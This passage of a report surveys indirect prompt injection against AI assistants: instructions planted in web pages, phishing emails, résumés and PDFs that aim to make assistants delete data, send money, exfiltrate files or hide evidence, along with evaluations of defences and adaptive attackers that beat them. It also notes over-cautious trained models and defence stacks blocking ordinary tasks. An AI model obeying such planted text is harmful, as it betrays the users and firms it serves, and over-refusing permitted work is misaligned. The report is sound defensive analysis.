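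A month earlier, Unit 42 had published an analysis of planted instructions that its monitoring had detected. The most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6%), followed by destroying data (14.2%). Unit 42 rates the severity of each case by what the instruction's author wanted, because it can rarely see whether the instruction worked. A blogger's hidden command to delete a database therefore counts as "critical" even if no AI system would run it. Only one of the 12 cases it describes in detail sought confidential information. That case was a notice at the foot of a personal website, which Unit 42 lists as an attempt to obtain a company's contact data.

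About 85% of the instructions in Unit 42's data relied on persuasion, including claims of "developer mode" and versions of the DAN character from 2022. People are evidently still copying prompts that were famous years ago, and these prompts are among the easiest for a developer to train against.

### Attempts to deceive AI systems for gain

Some of Unit 42's cases are clearly criminal. In December 2025 it reported a page selling "military glasses" with a fake discount and invented customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to get an AI advertisement checker to approve it. The attackers had labelled each attempt by how it was hidden, as if they were testing which would get through. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case of such an attack fooling an advertisement checker in real use. Other pages contained instructions meant to make AI agents spend money, including one to send $5,000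 to a PayPal account.

The security company Zscaler found two campaigns that planted instructions for AI agents in web pages, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One site posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both campaigns, the attackers first pushed their pages up the search results so that agents looking for information would be more likely to find them. Another company, Forcepoint, found ten planted instructions, according to the magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. Their aims included fraud and stealing the keys that programs use to log in to online services.

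Neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. But Forcepoint's researchers saw the same templates on several sites and took this as a sign of organised tools. They may be right, but shared templates are weak evidence, because most of the harmless instructions that Khodayari and colleagues found were also copies.

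People other than professional criminals also try to sway AI systems. Unit 42 mentions earlier cases in which job applicants added hidden text to their résumés asking to be hired, and people tried to manipulate reviews of academic papers. A reviewer may give a paper to a language model, and a hidden sentence in the paper can instruct the model to praise it. These indirect injections corrupt a decision without leaking private data, and Unit 42 groups them with the low-impact cases.

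### Phishing emails with two readers

Web pages are easy to search, but an office assistant is more obviously exposed through its mailbox. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) covers a phishing campaign, described by the email security company Barracuda in October 2026, that targeted employees and their AI assistants with the same message. The email looked like internal correspondence and came from a public-sector domain, which helped it get past filters that judge a sender's reputation. It carried a locked attachment and included the password in the message. Opening the attachment would lead to stolen login details or malware.

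The hidden text was meant for the assistant. It could make the assistant's morning summary describe the email as legitimate or urgent, so that an employee who had ignored the email might go back to it. The attack needs no tool call or outgoing channel because the employee opens the attachment, so restricting the assistant's ability to send data would not stop it.

Barracuda also described an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Its other examples included a résumé with instructions for a screening tool to give the candidate ten out of ten, and a technical documentation web page that could lead a coding assistant to insert a line of code that sends out login details.

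Barracuda did not say how widespread the phishing campaign was. Mascellino does not report whether any assistant followed the hidden text or whether the attackers obtained any data. An assistant might never have received the text. Arntz (2026) points out in *Phishing emails are baiting your AI assistant* that this depends on how each product extracts an email's contents before passing them to the model.

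The technique was known before October. Barracuda's *Threat Spotlight* (2025) described malicious prompts inside harmless-looking emails in July of the previous year. Attackers have therefore thought the method worth trying for at least 14 months, though they may have kept using it only because a few lines of hidden text take almost no effort to add.

### Tools for sale

In July 2026 the security company Proofpoint reported that sellers on closed criminal forums were advertising tools for indirect injection, with subscriptions from about $150 a month. Tarre (2026), in *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools*, lists generators for emails, PDF files, calendar invitations and web pages. Some samples were designed to steal private data, including a PDF with instructions for an AI agent to stop its task and email spreadsheet files to the attacker, and a calendar invitation with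 instructions to upload information and then delete the evidence.

The PDF attack resembles the planted email used to steal a password from AI assistants built on 2024 models in laboratory tests. However, an advertisement shows only that someone hopes to sell a tool. Proofpoint said the sellers were still experimenting and that it was uncertain how consistently AI agents would follow the hidden text. Proofpoint nevertheless calls the methods "explicitly not hypothetical", which is fair in the sense that the tools are for sale.

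### Confirmed thefts

None of these studies or news reports records a confirmed theft of confidential documents or email through an assistant that obeyed planted text. Yaniv Miron, a researcher at Proofpoint, told Tarre that "the vast majority of reporting has been driven by research efforts" and speculation. Underhill noted in *Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (November 2026) that Proofpoint had not established wide exploitation. Statements about individual products agree. Slack had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data, the US cybersecurity agency listed exploitation of EchoLeak as "none", and Cato knew of no real attacks using ReLeak.

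The lack of confirmed cases does not prove that no such theft has happened, since each statement covers one product or one set of data.

Google's explanation is that attackers used to consider indirect injection exotic and difficult, and that an AI system that followed an injected instruction often couldn't carry out the harmful action reliably. The second reason fits older laboratory results, in which weak models followed a planted instruction but then got the tool call wrong. It applies less well to assistants that can search a mailbox and run code. Google expects attacks to become more common and more sophisticated as agents become more capable and attackers use AI to automate their work.

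Criminals also have easier methods, and this explanation has the most direct evidence. Proofpoint found that they still rely heavily on deceiving people, because it works. The campaign Barracuda described still used a traditional lure, with the hidden text added to it. An attacker who gets an employee's password can read the whole mailbox without relying on the assistant to retrieve the right email and obey it.

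The researchers who found EchoLeak and the ReLeak flaws kept the details private until Microsoft had fixed them, so a criminal who copied the published attacks would have found that they no longer worked. This may be why Google saw so little reuse of published theft prompts, but it would not stop criminals who found flaws of their own. The fixes took weeks or months, so anyone else who had found the same flaws would have had time to use them.

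Thefts may have occurred without leaving a visible trace. The EchoLeak email contained an instruction that Copilot never mention the email, and one of the ReLeak attacks sent the data from Microsoft's servers after the conversation had ended. A firm that later discovered that its documents had leaked might well blame a stolen password. If the hidden text in Barracuda's emails ever worked, the victim probably recorded the incident as ordinary phishing. To find the real cause, a firm would need a log of what its assistant had read and which tools it had called. Underhill advises security teams to keep such a log.

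Missing traces can't explain the findings on the web, though, because Khodayari and colleagues counted the planted instructions directly rather than relying on victims to notice them. Attempts to steal data through public web pages seem to have been rare in late 2025, leaving aside attacks that avoid the stock phrases. No comparable count exists for email. Outsiders can't search private mailboxes, and Barracuda, which filters customers' email, published examples without a total.

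## Tests of defences

An assistant that refused every request would never leak the door code, but nobody would use it. A test of a defence therefore needs two numbers: the attack success rate and the share of ordinary tasks that the assistant still completes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DEFENSE COMPOSER*, measured both for 13 defences, alone and in combination. They used the AgentDojo test suite, with an assistant built on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each combination faced 40 ordinary tasks and 240 attacks. The table gives some of the results:

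| Defences | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% |
| Delimiters, tool filter | 77.5% | 0.4% |
| Spotlighting, text cleaner | 57.5% | 2.9% |
| Action checker, command remover | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Spotlighting, text cleaner, action checker, command remover | 5.0% | 0.0% |

The four defences in the last row stopped every attack, but the assistant completed only two of the 40 tasks. Chen and colleagues examined the 38 failures and blamed 30 on the defences interfering with each other. For example, one defence would remove the information in a document that justified a legitimate action, and the next would then block the action. Fixing how the defences passed text along raised the completion rate to 35%.

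With the delimiters and tool filter, the assistant completed only one fewer task out of 40. However, all these attacks were fixed in advance, and the results in the second row are worse when attackers can adapt to the defence.

### Marking untrusted text

The easiest defence to add is to mark outside text and warn the model about it. The developer's software puts each email or document between two delimiters, such as a pair of tags, and the developer instructs the model in the system prompt to treat everything between them as data. Some developers use a random string as the delimiter, because an attacker who can't guess it can't fake the end of the marked passage. Spotlighting extends this idea, and some versions change the outside text itself so that every part of it is marked, for instance by putting a special character between the words.

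The most demanding test of spotlighting so far is the LLMail-Inject contest, in which 53% of the teams that attempted the theft level got past the defence. Spotlighting works only if the model follows the marks, and the experiments on role confusion suggest that writing style can influence a model more than a label does. Considus' *Prompt injection, where each Proton Bridge MCP defence stops* (2026) compares the label its own software puts on attachments to a "no junk mail" sticker on a letterbox, which doesn't stop anyone who intends to ignore it.

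Marking adds few tokens and usually does little harm. But Chen and colleagues found that the markers sometimes corrupted the name of a file the assistant needed, or set off another defence. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines the marks used in spotlighting with a hardened system prompt and a separate detector.

### Filters

A filter tries to find the injected instruction before the model acts on it. Evertz and colleagues tested three filters, along with two kinds of delimiter, on the assistants whose models had extra training in using tools. One filter asked a second language model whether the input was malicious. Another was PromptGuard, a small classifier that Meta had trained on a large collection of attacks. The third measured perplexity, which is how surprising a language model finds a text:

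PPL(x) = exp( −(1/t) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) )

Here t is the number of tokens in the text x, and p is the probability the model gave each token after reading the earlier ones. A string of gibberish scores high, so this filter might catch the computed strings that helped planted emails rank well in a search. But a politely worded planted email about a delivery would score much like any other email.

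The five defences cut the attack success rate by a factor of only 1.5 to 2.7, depending on the model. The most vulnerable assistant, built on Llama 3.1 70B, still leaked the secret in 24.35% of attempts. These figures are averages over all five defences, so one may have done much better than the rest. The models and filters date from 2024 or earlier.

Better filters have since achieved larger reductions. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 as a browser assistant, an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone. The company's older safeguards reduced this rate to 7.6%, and its improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

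Injections that look like normal work are the hardest to detect. According to He and colleagues, an injection describing an invented company procedure got past PromptArmor, a filter designed to neutralise suspicious text. In the EchoLeak attack, a classifier missed a malicious email for a similar reason, and a stricter classifier would have blocked more genuine mail.

Picking out the data an assistant needs may be easier than recognising an attack. In *Defense Against Indirect Prompt Injection via Tool Result Parsing*, Yu, Cheng and Liu (2026) had a model state before each tool call what information it expected and in what format. A model then extracted only that information from the result. For the hotel request, the assistant would receive an amount of money but not the rest of the travel policy, including a planted sentence about the door code.

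This doesn't work when the user wants a summary of a whole email. Yu and colleagues then show the text to a model and, if it prompts a tool call, have the model remove the passages responsible. Combining the two methods brought the attack success rate below 1% with three open models on AgentDojo, and the models completed a moderate share of their tasks. However, they tried only three standard attacks, and a false hotel limit would pass the format check because it is also an amount of money.

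Other filters examine the assistant's action instead of the text. AttriGuard, built by He and colleagues, tests whether planted text caused a tool call. Suppose an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail and the assistant proposes to search for the door code. AttriGuard runs that step again with the mail rewritten to keep the facts but weaken anything that could act as a command. If the assistant no longer proposes the search, the email must have caused it, and AttriGuard blocks the call. If the employee had asked for the search, the assistant would propose it again and AttriGuard would allow it.

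AttriGuard stopped every fixed attack in tests by He and colleagues, but the assistant completed about 3% fewer ordinary tasks and used twice as many tokens. An automated attacker that was given details of the defence and could keep revising its text succeeded 6.6% of the time with Gemini 2.5. The same attacker succeeded between 29.5% and 82% of the time against earlier defences that had done well on fixed attacks. These are the designers' own results. AttriGuard isn't designed to stop attacks that only change what the assistant tells the user.

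Checking actions can also be slow. Chen and colleagues' combination of an action checker and a command remover took an average of 935 seconds per task, compared with 15 seconds for the undefended assistant.

### Training and the developers' published rates

Developers can also train the model to ignore planted instructions. OpenAI did this with the instruction hierarchy, with large but incomplete gains. StruQ marks data with a new separator and, as Yu and colleagues explain, fine-tunes the model to tell data from instructions. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of answers, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, so that it learns to prefer the first.

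He and colleagues included trained models in their comparison with 13 earlier defences. Many of the 13 stopped nearly all attacks that used stock phrases but gave limited protection when the injection looked like part of a routine workflow. Training can also make a model too cautious, as it did with the fine-tuned models that ignored half of the probes they should have obeyed.

The large developers now train their models against injection and publish some of the results. In September 2026 Anthropic reported how its models did on a benchmark run by Gray Swan, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks from public contests. Gray Swan had chosen attacks that worked on several models. The figures are the chances that an attacker succeeds at least once:

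| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash was the most resistant model from a company other than Anthropic, with an attack success rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The comparison doesn't obviously favour Anthropic, because the Claude models ran without filters made for prompt injection, while the others may have had them. No attack succeeded within 15 attempts in scenarios where Fable 5.1 used ordinary tools, as an office assistant does. Most of the successful attacks on it came when it operated a computer through the screen.

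Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the new model did as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test. (A system card is the safety report that a developer publishes with a model.)

In August, OpenAI published attack success rates for its GPT-5.6 models. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, an automated attacker called GPT-Red succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. OpenAI says new training methods made GPT-6 Astra significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than Sol, but that result doesn't show how well Astra resists instructions in a stranger's email.

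OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models ranked in opposite orders for resistance to prompt injection in its own tests and Gray Swan's. Sol was the most resistant and Luna the least on Gray Swan's benchmark, which Schneier reported in July. Luna was the most resistant in OpenAI's tests of indirect prompt injection. A firm choosing between the models would therefore find a published rate hard to use without knowing what the attacks were and what the assistant was doing.

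Google has published less. In a comparison of documents up to May 2026, VentureBeat lists no prompt injection benchmark from Google for its Gemini 3 models, so outsiders have to rely on tests such as Gray Swan's.

Even for one model, the success rate of attacks can depend heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%. Safeguards reduced that chance only to 57.1%.

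### Why fixed attacks overstate protection

A developer can prepare for a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker can keep changing the text until it gets past the defence. Many published defences have failed against such attackers. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr and colleagues, 2025) reports that stronger, adaptive attacks got past defences against both jailbreaks and prompt injection.

Chen and colleagues' results show the effect on a small scale. When attacks were tailored to each combination of defences, their success rate rose from 0.4% to 8% against the delimiters and tool filter, and from zero to 8% against the four defences that had stopped nearly all useful work. The extra defences therefore made the assistant almost useless without making it harder for a prepared attacker to beat.

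Anthropic's own tests contain a more dramatic example. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learns from its failures. Gray Swan trained it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts at each of the same scenarios against newer ones. It later built a stronger version, with longer training and more varied attacks. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded when the models could reason before answering. "Probes" are Anthropic's filters, which inspect each tool result before the model acts on it:

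| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

Opus 5 itself did not change between the first column and the second, but anyone who saw only the 2.68% figure would have thought it well protected.

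The probes cut the attack success rate against Opus 5 by four-fifths, but with 200 attempts the attacker still succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios. For Fable 5.1, the probes only reduced the number of scenarios in which an attack succeeded from 38 to 36. A filter like this is much more useful against an attacker who can send only one email than against one who can keep trying unnoticed.

When a request to Fable 5.1 looks like hacking, Anthropic passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This happened to about 64% of the requests in the stronger test, and every successful attack came through the older model. None succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself, but those requests were not a random sample. The most threatening requests may have gone to Opus 4.8, so nobody knows how Fable 5.1 would have handled them.

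Anthropic calls the test "highly permissive", which is fair because Shade practised on the same scenarios used in the test. An ordinary attacker doesn't know how a firm has set up its assistant and risks detection with every failed email, so these rates overstate the danger from such an attacker. The true rate for a particular firm could lie almost anywhere between these rates and those from fixed attacks, which understate the danger from a skilled attacker.

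A benchmark of fixed attacks becomes harder when its makers add new ones. In July, attacks on Opus 5 in Gray Swan's benchmark had a 2.0% success rate within 15 attempts. By September the rate was 4.8%, after Anthropic had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to the set it reported. The test had also begun to pass some requests to the older model, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

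### Limits outside the model

All these defences rely on a language model to classify texts or actions as safe or unsafe. The firm can also limit which actions the assistant can take, regardless of how the model classifies them. The simplest limit is least access, which means giving the assistant only the files and tools it needs.

The tool filter in Chen and colleagues' table applies this idea to each request. A model selects the tools needed for the user's request, and the assistant receives only those. If an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant gets the tool for reading mail but not the one for sending it. Combined with delimiters, the filter reduced the number of tokens by 40%. It also raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 63.8% to 75.0%, because fewer attacks diverted the assistant.

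Considus describes several fixed limits in its software for connecting AI assistants to Proton Mail. In the middle of three settings, the assistant can file, label and draft messages but has no tool for sending them. Considus prefers this to a tool that refuses dangerous requests, because a model might be persuaded to get round a refusal but can't use a tool that doesn't exist. The employee who wanted to email the hotel limit to a colleague would get a finished draft and have to send it themselves.

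When sending is allowed, the software checks where the recipient's address has appeared. The assistant can write to an address that has appeared in the sender or recipient fields of an email, but not to one that has appeared only in the text of a message or in an attachment. If a planted email contains an instruction to forward all invoices to a new address, the software blocks the message even if the model tries to send it.

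The rule also blocks some legitimate requests. If a new supplier's address appears only in an attached contract, an employee who wants the assistant to write to it would first have to add the address to a settings file that the assistant can't change. A fixed list of approved recipients would be stricter, since the Considus rule allows mail to any existing correspondent, but it would need more upkeep.

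Human confirmation is a weaker limit. Considus requires the assistant to show the user the recipient, subject and text before it sends a message, and then to mark the message as confirmed. The company calls this a speed bump, because a misled assistant could mark the message as confirmed without the user's approval. The check is more secure if the mail program displays the message and waits for a click, but it still depends on the user reading carefully. An employee would probably notice a stranger's address, but a wrong hotel limit in an email to the right colleague would be much harder to spot. Someone who approves dozens of messages a day may also stop reading them closely.

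Considus describes what its software's limits should do but gives no results from attacks on the software, so the code could still have gaps like those the ReLeak attacks exploited in Copilot.

### Planning before reading

CaMeL fixes the assistant's plan before the assistant reads any untrusted text. One model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a short program. A second model reads the emails and documents, but it has no tools and can return only the values the program specifies. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

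For the hotel request, the plan would be roughly this:

1. Search the firm's files for the travel policy.
2. Extract the hotel limit from it, as an amount of money.
3. Email that amount to the colleague whom the employee named.

Suppose someone has planted an instruction in the policy telling the assistant to find the door code and send it to an outside address. The instruction may influence the second model, but that model can't search for files or send messages. The plan contains one search and one email, and the recipient comes from the employee's own request, so the attack fails even if nobody detects it.

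The planted text could still change the amount, because the plan requires the assistant to take the amount from the document. The design also does not protect against an employee who asks for the door code, since the plan then comes from the attacker.

The same design blocks some useful work. If the employee asks the assistant to deal with whatever the morning's mail requires, the first model can't write a plan, because it hasn't read the mail. One sender might ask for a copy of the travel policy and another might propose a new time for a meeting. An ordinary assistant would read each message and choose the right tool. Under CaMeL, the employee has to read the mail and make a separate request for each job. It is less of a problem if the user describes a choice in advance, such as emailing Alice if a web page is in English and Bob if it isn't, because the plan can include both possibilities.

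He and colleagues found that CaMeL stopped every fixed attack in their tests, but it completed about 20% fewer ordinary tasks than an undefended assistant and used about five times as many tokens. They were comparing it with their own defence, which has much lower overhead, but their criticism is consistent with how CaMeL works, because a plan made in advance can't respond to something unexpected.

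Microsoft has developed a related design called FIDES, which PYMNTS describes as preventing indirect injection deterministically through "information flow control". Such systems label data by its source and refuse certain actions when data labelled as untrusted could have influenced them. For example, an assistant that had read a stranger's email could still search the firm's files, but could no longer send anything outside the firm. The guarantee depends on the labels and rules being correct. If the firm mislabels a shared folder as trusted, a planted document in it will pass every check.

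### Whether training can make the risk acceptable

Some researchers and developers expect training, combined with good filters around the model, to make attacks rare enough for firms to accept. Others think only limits on what the assistant can access and do can protect a firm, because an attacker will always find some text that works.

The first group can point to rapid progress. In August 2025, Willison (2025) quoted Schneier's view that "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." Eleven months later, Schneier still thought prevention impossible in general but wrote that developers were getting much better at blocking injections in specific cases. The Decoder was more optimistic in its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, after none of the attacks in Anthropic's 129 browser scenarios succeeded against Opus 5 with the company's safeguards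 on.

In September, Anthropic repeated the browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each. Attacks succeeded 2.64% of the time against Fable 5.1 alone, and never when Anthropic added its probes and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. The attacks had worked against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and nobody had revised them to get past the safeguards. The result is therefore good evidence that attacks copied from elsewhere will fail, but weaker evidence about new ones.

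The second group can cite a stronger attacker that Gray Swan trained. It succeeded in over 90% of its attempts on Opus 5, compared with under 3% for the earlier attacker, although Opus 5 was one of the most resistant models on the market. The Decoder notes that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. Evertz and colleagues concluded from experiments on 2024 models that current assistants can't safely have access to sensitive information. That conclusion is too strong for the best models now, but their advice to protect the whole system and not just the model holds up better.

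An attacker who sends the same email to enough firms will find some victims even if the success rate is low. Training reduces the number of victims, while a rule against sending mail to unknown addresses would prevent theft by email at every firm that applied the rule correctly.

Limits on the assistant's actions are therefore most useful where the harm requires a particular action, such as opening the file with the door code or sending a message outside the firm. Software can block that action without understanding the text behind it. It can't detect an incorrect hotel limit or a summary that wrongly describes a phishing email as urgent, because the assistant produces both by doing what the user asked. For those attacks, a firm has to rely on the model's training, filters, or an employee who checks the original document.
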